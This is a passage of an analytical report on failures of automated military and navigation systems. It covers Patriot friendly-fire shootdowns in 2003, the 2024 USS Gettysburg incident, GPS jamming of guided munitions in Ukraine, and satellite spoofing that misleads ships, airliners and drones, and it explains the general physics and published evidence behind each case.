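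One factor was the classification rule. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. Like a low detection threshold, broad criteria increase false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the known threat from Iraq.

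Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake, but a missing reply does not prove that an object is hostile. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any query during its mission. There were procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the failure.

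The Patriot battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry found that this made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on what was wrong with the aircraft's IFF unit, since a power failure that disabled the whole unit would have stopped Mode 1 replies too.

The crew also had limited information, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

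The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

American investigators focused more on the aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's failed IFF for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it also faulted the rules. The British explanation is more convincing, because a weapon used near friendly aircraft has to allow for the occasional broken transponder.

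### A false track and a real aircraft

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the report to electromagnetic interference with the radar. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

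The physicist Theodore Postol had already suggested how interference could produce a missile track. In his account, two Patriot radars track the same aircraft using the same type of signal. The first radar receives the echo of its own pulse, then an echo of the second radar's pulse. If it mistakes the later echo for its own, it reports another object in the same direction but farther away. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds adds 15 km, half the distance light travels in that time.

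The false object can also move like a missile. Suppose an aircraft flies level at a height of 9 km, moving away from the radar at 250 metres per second, and the false object appears 15 km beyond it along the radar's line of sight. When the aircraft is 5 km away along the ground, the false object appears at a height of 22 km. Twenty seconds later, the aircraft is 10 km away and the line of sight is less steep, so the false object appears at only 19 km. The radar therefore reports an object that is descending while travelling at about 470 metres per second, nearly twice the aircraft's speed. With other distances and delays, the false track can match a short-range ballistic missile more closely.

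Postol rightly calls his explanation a guess in his title, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. Hawley's later account supports interference as the cause of the false track but does not confirm every step of the mechanism. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, false tracks caused by interference from neighbouring radars played no part in the Tornado's loss.

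Public accounts differ on how the second shootdown happened. In Hawley's version, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed the system to fire. The missile's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18.

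The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) draws on a Central Command summary and describes an intentional launch. In that version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

The accounts agree that people acted on a missile that did not exist. If interference caused the reports from both batteries, their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile, because the errors had a common source. Comparing the exact positions might have exposed the problem, because each false object lies on the line from its own radar to the aircraft, and two radars in different places should therefore put it in different places. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that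 American air-defence systems lacked the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

### What the exercises had already shown

The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot successfully intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. Its other two engagements were against friendly aircraft. These made up 18% of the 11 engagements, which limited how far anyone could trust a decision to fire. The danger to any given flight was still small, because coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot engaged only two of them, or 0.005%.

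Even a small error rate matters when an alarm is meant to detect a rare event. If IFF had failed on just 1% of flights (an invented figure), 410 friendly flights would have gone unidentified, while there were only nine hostile missiles. The flight-path criteria would then have had to distinguish nearly all of those aircraft from missiles. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

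The Army had seen warning signs. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not teach crews about it. Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

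Testing of the Patriot had revealed the kind of failure that later killed people, but too little changed as a result. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which soldiers tried the system only once it was too late to change the basic design. This explanation fits the classification and IFF problems well but the interference less well, and the study accepts that the false tracks were relatively unpredictable. MIT Technology Review reported a harsher view from the defence analyst John Pike, who thought the Army had failed to anticipate how several batteries could interfere with one another and had used them in ways it had not practised in peacetime.

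### Who could reject the machine's report

The Patriot cases show that whether a human in charge catches a machine's mistakes depends greatly on that person's circumstances, though Petrov is often presented as proof that the human will catch them.

Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about one minute. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so he could think for a few minutes and later check his judgement against radar. For Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles, an Army briefing that Postol reproduces estimates three to four minutes from launch to impact, including about 40 seconds before the missile rises above the radar's horizon.

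He also knew how the software worked and that it was immature, while the Army had taught Patriot crews that their software was reliable. Their training emphasised what an Army investigation called "rote drills". Hawley (2017) argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

Petrov had reason to doubt his alarm because it reported only five missiles, which made little sense as the start of a nuclear war. The Patriot crews saw a report of a single missile, which was plausible in a country where the enemy was firing missiles. They would have needed outside information, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft, to have a reason to doubt that report.

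The consequences of doing nothing also differed. If Petrov rejected the alarm, no weapon would fire as a result, and others could still overrule him. A Patriot crew that rejected a real alarm could die within a minute. In automatic mode, the system could fire if the crew did nothing.

More human control can make missile defence too slow. The Defense Science Board recommended more control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that there was often too little time to obtain this against ballistic missiles, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the harm the restriction might have caused remained unknown.

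*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* describes how the Army improved communications, classification software and training after the war. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of upgraded software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

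### The same mistake at sea in 2024

A Navy investigation describes a more recent shootdown with several of the same causes. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship fired at a second F/A-18F about a minute later, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

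The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the data link that shared aircraft positions had also deteriorated. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, so they had no reason to suspect their own equipment when an identification was missing. Similarly, the Patriot crew in Kuwait had no way to tell that the Tornado's transponder had failed.

Checking was harder because the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and a radar aircraft overhead had technical problems. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators held the captain responsible, finding that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy also found that the software fault affecting IFF was not confined to the Gettysburg or to cruisers, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults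 in the combat system.

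## Satellite-guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, Russian forces jammed the satellite signals that guide some weapons. The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell. In early 2023, more than half of the Excalibur shells fired in Ukraine hit their targets, but by August fewer than one in ten did.

### Why GPS is easy to jam

A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm, or about a seventh of a trillionth of a milliwatt. The unit dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt, and each 10-decibel increase multiplies the power by ten.

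A signal sent at 10 watts (40 dBm) from a transmitter 10 km away and in clear view weakens by about 116 decibels as it spreads out, so it arrives at about −76 dBm. That is some 52 decibels stronger than the satellite signal, or more than 100,000 times the power. The difference is mainly due to distance, because the satellite is about 20,200 km away, roughly 2,000 times as far as the transmitter, and power falls with the square of distance.

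The Russian army's Zhitel jammer has a power of 10 kilowatts, according to *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The commentary estimates that the jammer's signal would arrive at −53 to −56 dBm 30 km away, more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signal. According to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, Russia had placed about one large electronic-warfare system along every 10 km of the front. Hills and buildings often shield a receiver on the ground, but a shell or bomb high in the air is exposed to transmitters over a wide area.

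A receiver can pick out a satellite's code from somewhat stronger noise because it has the pattern in advance and adds up many repetitions of it. Jamming therefore has to exceed the satellite signal by some margin to succeed, and a factor of 100,000 is generally enough against an ordinary receiver.

### How a weapon can stay on course

A directional antenna combines the signals from several small elements so that waves from chosen directions cancel out. This lets the receiver suppress a jammer on the ground and still pick up the satellites overhead. Each extra element lets it suppress roughly one more source of interference. If such an antenna weakened the 10-watt jammer's signal a thousandfold, the jamming would be about 160 times as strong as the GPS signal, which a good receiver can tolerate.

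Encryption helps mainly against forged signals. The United States encrypts its military GPS signal, so a receiver can reject transmissions that lack the right encryption. But encryption does not make the signal stronger, and an expert quoted by RUSI warned that a powerful jammer can still keep a receiver from picking it up.

When a weapon loses GPS altogether, it can fall back on inertial navigation. If its accelerometers misjudge acceleration by a constant amount *b*, the computed speed is wrong by *bt* after *t* seconds, and the computed position is wrong by

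½*bt*²

Without GPS, a constant accelerometer error of 0.001 g, a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, produces a position error of about 4 metres after 30 seconds, 18 metres after 60 and 49 metres after 100. Doubling the time without GPS quadruples the position error, so a weapon that loses the signal just before impact may still hit, while one that loses it soon after launch probably won't.

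The formula also assumes that the weapon's position and speed estimates were exact when it lost the signal. If the speed estimate was wrong by half a metre per second, that adds another 30 metres of error after a minute.

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, is less accurate when GPS is jammed. According to US Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post, half of the bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS, and within 30 metres without it for flights of up to 100 seconds. The 30-metre figure holds only if the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate GPS position before release. Western aircraft also supply encrypted GPS data, but Kyiv Post reports that it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets can.

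### Excalibur in American tests

Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that uses GPS and inertial navigation to glide to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. The US Army did not design the first version to resist jamming, but the manufacturer later redesigned the antennas and software.

*Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes trials of a later version in Arizona in January and February 2014. The median miss was 2.0 metres for all shells, and 3.7 metres for those fired at a range of 32 km without jamming. The shell met the Army's accuracy requirement of 10 metres with or without GPS jamming. Its reliability was 97%, against a requirement of 90%.

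The report does not give the number, strength or location of the jammers used in the trials. At a range of 32 km a shell flies for more than a minute, so an accelerometer error of 0.001 g would carry it at least 18 metres off course. Since the shells achieved 10-metre accuracy under jamming, they probably either kept GPS for much of the flight or had considerably better accelerometers than that. The trials were good evidence that Excalibur could resist the jamming used in Arizona, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a war, where the enemy could add jammers, move them and learn from each shell that landed. Ukraine may also have received older versions than the one tested in 2014.

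### How far the hit rate fell

Excalibur reached Ukraine in March 2022 and suddenly began missing its targets a year later, according to The Kyiv Independent. The published hit rates all show a steep decline, but its speed varies among them.

In *Too Critical to Fail*, a statement to a US congressional subcommittee, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said that the Excalibur shell's hit rate fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% after six weeks (Patt, 2024). He credited this and his other Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling of RUSI. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that gave a lower starting rate and showed a decline over several months. The New York Times saw one of two Ukrainian reports, and Kyiv Post relays its figures, which cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023.

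| Source | Hit rate at first | Hit rate later | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, crediting Watling | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| The Washington Post | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months in 2023 |
| The New York Times, relayed by Kyiv Post | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |

The two newspapers were apparently describing the same Ukrainian research, so their agreement adds little. Patt's 6% may come from it too.

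Patt's six-week figure is hard to reconcile with the other accounts if the six weeks began when Excalibur arrived in Ukraine. The hit rate would then have collapsed by about May 2022, but it was still 55% the following January. The figure makes more sense if it describes one part of the front, or the period after Russia began jamming the shell heavily. A unit that received its first shells in a heavily jammed area could have seen its hit rate collapse in six weeks, while the national average took months to fall.

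The Ukrainian assessment relied on direct visual observation, and by its own account, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and many of these went unobserved. If observers saw only 17 shells land in August and one of them hit, the observed hit rate would be 6%. A true hit rate of 25% would still produce a result that poor about 5% of the time. The final figure is therefore uncertain, but a true rate near 55% would be very unlikely to produce it.

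The reported costs do not quite match the hit rates either. The report puts the cost of a successful strike at $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August. At $100,000 per shell, that is three shells per hit in January and 19 in August, or hit rates of 33% and 5%. The 5% rate matches the report's worst case of one hit in 19, but 33% is well below 55%. Perhaps the report used more than one price or more than one definition of a hit.

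Kyiv Post points out that nobody has published how close a shell had to land to count as a hit, and the hit rate depends heavily on that distance. The next table uses JDAM's two published accuracies and assumes misses follow a bell curve in each direction.

| A hit means landing within | Hit rate if half land within 5 m | Hit rate if half land within 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 50% | 2% |
| 10 m | 94% | 7% |
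| 20 m | Over 99% | 27% |
| 30 m | Over 99% | 50% |

If a hit means landing within 10 metres of the target, the hit rate falls from 94% to 7%, even though half of the weapons still land within 30 metres. Ordinary inertial drift could therefore be enough to cause a fall like Excalibur's. A weapon with a larger warhead would lose less usefulness from the same drift, because it can destroy many targets from 20 or 30 metres away.

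### Did jamming cause all the misses?

Kyiv Post argues that Ukrainian procedures may have contributed considerably to Excalibur's misses. The shell requires special calculations and programming before each shot, and crews in a hurry may have skipped steps. The target coordinates could also have been wrong. Ukrainian troops often find targets with drones, whose own positions may be unreliable under jamming, and the troops may have mixed coordinate systems or misjudged the target's height. A shell descending at 45 degrees towards a point 20 metres above the real target lands 20 metres beyond it.

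These errors could explain why the hit rate was only 55% in January, even though American tests had shown a median miss of 2 metres. They are a less convincing explanation for the later fall, because crews would have had to become much more careless within a few months. That is possible, since Ukraine's summer counteroffensive was under way by August, but carelessness seems unlikely to account for most of the fall.

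Some guided shells supplied by other countries did not use GPS but also became less effective, according to The Washington Post, which could not establish why. Something besides satellite jamming must have reduced their hit rates, and it may have affected Excalibur as well. Jamming was probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline, but the published figures do not show what share of the misses it caused.

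Ukraine's military stopped using Excalibur in 2023. Ukrainian officials said the United States stopped supplying it about six months before the Post's May 2024 report.

### Bombs and rockets

JDAM bombs went through a similar decline but partly recovered. Ukraine introduced them in February 2023, and within weeks their success rate dropped, with misses ranging from about 20 metres to 1.2 km. A 20-metre miss is within the bomb's published accuracy without GPS. Drift alone is unlikely to explain a 1.2 km miss, because an accelerometer error that causes 30 metres of drift in 100 seconds would take more than ten minutes to cause 1.2 km. A poor starting position from the aircraft or a forged satellite signal could cause a miss that large.

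The manufacturer delivered improved guidance systems in May 2023. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached a low in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year. The hit rate improved when only the guidance system had changed, which is good evidence that jamming had caused many of the earlier misses. Ukraine still wants the weapon, and in May 2026 the US government approved the sale of 1,532 more kits, at an estimated cost of $373.6 million including support (Jennings, 2026, *US approves extended range JDAMs for Ukraine*).

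The Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) is a GBU-39, a small gliding bomb, adapted for launch from the ground by rocket. According to the Ukrainian assessments, nearly 90% of the GBU-39s that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, but officials described the ground-launched version as ineffective. The assessments attribute the GBU-39's success partly to its small size, which makes it hard to detect and intercept, but both versions use much the same bomb, so size cannot explain the difference. The ground-launched bomb may suffer more from jamming because no aircraft gives it an accurate position and speed just before release.

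William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that a weapon which experts identified as GLSDB had failed for several reasons, including jamming and logistical problems. He added that soldiers fighting for their lives will try a new weapon three times and then "throw it aside". Three attempts are too few to estimate a hit rate, since a weapon that hits half the time would miss all three in one case out of eight, but a unit under fire has good reason to stop using a weapon that keeps missing. As of May 2024, American engineers were still adjusting GLSDB.

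Guided rockets fired from the American HIMARS launcher did better at first. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites RUSI figures that put their successful hits at 70% in 2022, 30% in 2023 and 2024, and about 8% in 2025. The figures come from *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), which calls electronic warfare a critical part of Russia's air defences but does not analyse it in detail.

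Russia also shoots down many of these rockets. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that changes in Russian air defence often allow it to intercept more than half of such munitions. If Russia intercepted half in 2025, about 16% of the others would have hit their targets. That is far below 70%, so interception alone probably does not explain the fall. Jamming, decoys and outdated target information could each explain part of the remaining fall.

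A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. The same article reports that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. Both assessments can be reasonable for different targets, because a 15-metre miss may still destroy an ammunition dump but will leave a narrow bridge standing. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its allies for old, unguided cluster rockets, which jamming cannot affect and which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

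### How quickly each side adapted

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. A radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement. JDAM's early decline fits his two-week figure fairly well, but Excalibur does not if it worked for most of a year, and neither does the GBU-39, which Ukraine received in November 2023. The two-week figure therefore seems to describe the fastest cases.

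His main argument was that software has to change as quickly as the enemy does. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50% "efficiency", he said, while those that depended on companies struggled to reach 20%. Units with their own programmers may also have had better pilots and more money, so the comparison probably overstates the value of programming. Still, a repair that took a year would have come much too late for JDAM. Its improved guidance arrived about three months after the bomb was introduced, and two months later Russian countermeasures had reduced the hit rate again.

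Anatoliy Khrapchynsky, an executive at a Ukrainian company that makes anti-drone equipment, told The Kyiv Independent that Russian electronic warfare was overrated. He cited four Russian aircraft lost in May 2023 despite equipment meant to protect them from radar. Jamming radar differs from jamming GPS, so those losses are weak evidence of whether Russia can divert satellite-guided weapons.

Changes to hardware have taken years. The U.S. Army has been upgrading Excalibur and has developed an anti-jam version of a cheaper guidance kit for ordinary shells. A more ambitious Excalibur variant, with a seeker that finds the target itself, passed a design test in December 2025 (Molinelli, 2025, *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test*). An inertial error of 18 metres matters little if a seeker can search an area 200 metres wide. Many drone makers have turned to cameras for the same reason.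 But the Excalibur test covered only one component, and it came more than two years after the original shell's hit rate had collapsed.

Ukrainian forces have also sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, with some success. A powerful jammer is relatively easy to locate because it has to transmit. It can also disrupt the Russian army's own communications and satellite navigation.

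Russia has had to protect its own satellite-guided bombs from Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) traces the development of the bombs' directional antenna, Kometa. The early version had four elements. An eight-element version appeared by March 2024 and a 12-element version by April 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia now mass-produces a 16-element version. Texty.org.ua's *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (2026) reports that some bombs carry two 16-element antennas.

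Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data-journalism outlet, used satellite images to estimate how much the bombs' accuracy had improved. Near Selidovo in June 2025, its researchers counted 704 craters, of which 285 were outside open fields, mostly along tree lines where troops shelter. Random scatter would have put about 218 craters outside open fields, so the bombs hit those areas 1.3 times as often as chance. On another part of the front, near Huliaipole, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5 from May to July 2026. The researchers attribute the improvement to the new antennas but acknowledge they do not know what the bombs were aimed at.

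The ratios also depend on the landscape. If accurate bombs always hit treelines and the others fall at random, about 14% of the bombs near Selidovo were accurate. On the same assumption, if treelines cover 20% of the area near Huliaipole (an invented figure), the ratios there imply that between 25% and 63% of the bombs were accurate. If treelines cover only 10%, the range is 11% to 28%, and the lower end is no improvement on Selidovo. Most of this range still points to better accuracy, as does a Ukrainian soldier's account to Texty.org.ua that most bombs used to fall in open fields.

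Accuracy near Huliaipole fell slightly between May and July 2026. The researchers think Ukraine may have begun to adapt its jamming to the new antennas, although a change in Russia's targets could also explain the drop.

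## Forged satellite positions: ships, aircraft and drones led astray

A spoofed receiver appears to work normally, unlike a jammed one, so other automatic systems act on its false position or time. Spoofing has made ships' charts show other ships on dry land and airliners' warning computers order climbs away from terrain that was not there. It may also have helped send Ukrainian attack drones into Finland and the Baltic states.

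### How a forged signal produces a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its location and the time. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. One microsecond of extra delay adds 300 metres to the calculated distance.

A spoofer imitates the signals of several satellites, timed to match a position its operator has chosen. It usually sends them all from a single antenna, according to Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas who built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008. The forged signals so all take the same extra time to reach a receiver, which treats the delay as an error in its own clock. Receivers on a tanker 10 km from the antenna and a tug 40 km away calculate the same false position,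 and only their clock readings differ, by a tenth of a millisecond. This is why fooled ships tend to appear in tight clusters.

Spoofing often begins with jamming, because a receiver that is tracking real satellites may keep tracking them. Once jamming makes it lose them, it has to search again and may accept the strongest signals it finds.

### Ships on dry land

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, interference had affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* by Windward, a company that tracks shipping. Ships reported positions at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on land in Iran, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. One large tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six areas in a day. Windward calls all the interference jamming, but the ships that appeared together at an airport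 had most likely accepted a forged signal.

A forged position spreads through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio that broadcasts a ship's identity and the position from its satellite receiver to other ships and the shore. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Humphreys explains that an experienced crew soon notices when its own ship appears to be circling on land. The crew can then steer by radar and the shoreline, but it can no longer tell from the chart display where other ships are.

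Suppose two ships 5 km apart have both accepted the same forged position. Each ship's display shows the other at its own position. If only one has accepted it, the display may show the ships 50 km apart. Radar still measures 5 km, because it times its own echoes, but an echo doesn't identify the ship. Matching echoes to ships is hard in a strait 21 miles (34 km) wide that 130 to 150 ships cross on a normal day, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn.

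False positions also mislead people on shore. When AIS places a ship at an Iranian port it never visited, banks and insurers that check for such visits get a false alarm. Some operators switch AIS off, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. This prevents false reports about their own ships but makes the ships harder for other vessels to avoid.

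Counts of affected ships differ widely. Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* gives 283 vessels on the first day of the war, 559 on 7 March and 2,694 over the first eight days. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* gives more than 1,650 for 7 March, about three times the Lloyd's List figure. Part of the gap may be because Windward's count includes tugs and offshore vessels, while Lloyd's List refers to cargo-carrying ships. Both sources show more ships affected on 7 March than on the first day.

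The share of ships affected is even less certain. Windward puts the number of vessels in the area at about 10,000, so 1,100 affected ships would be about 11%. An analyst quoted in *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026) thought that the roughly 1,000 affected ships were half of those present.

It is also unclear who sent the signals. Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran was spoofing ships in the strait. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the interference could come from Iranian vessels or from Gulf states defending themselves against Iranian drones. Both explanations could be true, since a signal meant to mislead a drone also misleads any ship that receives it.

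### Warnings about mountains that are not there

Airliners carry a terrain-warning computer called the enhanced ground proximity warning system. Its basic functions use a radio altimeter, which times an echo from the ground below, so forged satellite signals do not affect them. But the altimeter cannot detect a mountain ahead. To detect one, the computer looks up the aircraft's position on a stored map and compares the height of the terrain with the aircraft's altitude, which it calculates partly from GPS.

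Suppose an airliner is cruising at 11,000 metres over ground 500 metres high, and a forged signal gives its altitude as 100 metres. If the computer uses that figure, it calculates that the aircraft is 400 metres underground and issues a "pull up" warning. A forged position can also suppress a real warning. If an aircraft is descending towards a mountain but the forged position places it over the sea, the computer's map shows no high ground ahead and the crew gets no alert. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists both false and missing warnings among the possible effects.

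According to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), written by 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, an aircraft's warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when real signals return. False alerts often continue until landing, and many crews cannot silence them.

Obeying a false terrain warning also carries risks. An airliner at cruising height has little spare power, so it quickly loses speed in a steep climb and could stall. It may also climb into the path of another aircraft. Between January and July 2024, one air traffic control centre received 36 reports of terrain warnings caused by spoofing and eight reports of climbs made without coordinating with controllers.

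Crews therefore learn to doubt terrain warnings. If, to use invented numbers, a crew gets a false warning on one flight in 20 and a real one on one flight in a million, only one warning in 50,000 is real. At 11,000 metres a crew can safely dismiss a terrain warning, because no mountain is that high. But the habit may carry over to the approach, when a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. OPSGROUP reports that crews already distrust warnings and react late.

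OPSGROUP's guidance suggests switching off the look-ahead function before entering a spoofing area, if the airline's procedures allow it. This prevents false alerts at cruising altitude but removes the warning of high ground ahead, so the crew must remember it is off.

A spoofed time signal can also break an aircraft's data link with controllers, and a spoofed position can make the autopilot steer the aircraft off its route. In September 2023 one spoofed aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

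### How many flights does spoofing affect?

Organisations that count pilots' reports get very different results from those that use data aircraft record or broadcast automatically. The reported cases below come from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, as relayed by EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), and from a Dutch aviation bureau cited in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025).

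| Original source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Reported spoofing | January 2023 to September 2024 | 10,497 |
| ICAO | Reported jamming | January 2023 to September 2024 | 25,756 |
| Dutch aviation bureau | Spoofing of Dutch pilots' aircraft | January to October 2024 | 983 |
| OPSGROUP, using data from SkAI Data Services | Flights spoofed, judged from broadcast positions | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | 41,000 |
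| IATA | Recorded losses of GPS signal | 2024 | 56.1 per 1,000 flights |
| IATA | Recorded losses of GPS signal | 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 per 1,000 flights |

OPSGROUP's figure for a single month is about four times ICAO's count of spoofing over 21 months, so reports evidently miss most cases. Some pilots told OPSGROUP that they had stopped reporting spoofing because they encountered it constantly. Fewer reports can therefore mean that pilots have got used to the problem. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* found 50 pilots' reports of GPS interference in an American database for 2024 and 40 for 2025, although the rate of signal loss recorded by IATA rose slightly.

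IATA's rate has doubled since 2021, when it was 28.1 per 1,000 flights. The rate mainly measures how often aircraft lose the signal, and a spoofed receiver may not lose it. In February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing, so its figures cannot show whether forged signals have become more common since 2024.

### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states

An autopilot steers to keep its reported position on its planned route. Suppose a drone is flying north towards a Russian port on the Gulf of Finland, and a forged signal places it 40 km east of its true position. The autopilot turns west until the reported position is back on the route, which puts the drone itself 40 km west of the route and possibly over Estonia. If the forged signal instead keeps reporting the same fixed position, the reported distance to the target never shrinks, and the drone flies on until it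 runs out of fuel or hits something.

Jamming can also divert a drone. A simple drone that can no longer determine its position can hold a compass heading and airspeed, but a crosswind of 10 metres per second will carry it 36 km sideways in an hour.

The clearest official findings come from Finland, where four drones came down in March and April 2026. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) ("explosives in drones that strayed into Finland") reports that police and the Border Guard confirmed the drones came from Ukraine and had not been aimed at Finland. The investigators concluded that the weather and strong satellite-navigation interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland had contributed to the diversion. Interference can mean jamming or spoofing, so the finding doesn't establish that the drones followed forged positions.

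The public evidence is weaker for the Baltic cases. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, describes crashes in Lithuania on 23 March and in Latvia and Estonia two days later. The drone in Estonia hit a power-station chimney without interrupting the electricity supply. OSW considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026), Estonia's defence ministry said the drones had strayed or been diverted, and left the exact circumstances to an investigation led by prosecutors.

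The incursions continued in May, when a Ukrainian drone struck an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia, as Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports. NATO fighters later shot down another drone over Latvia, and the Latvian defence ministry again blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there* (2026).

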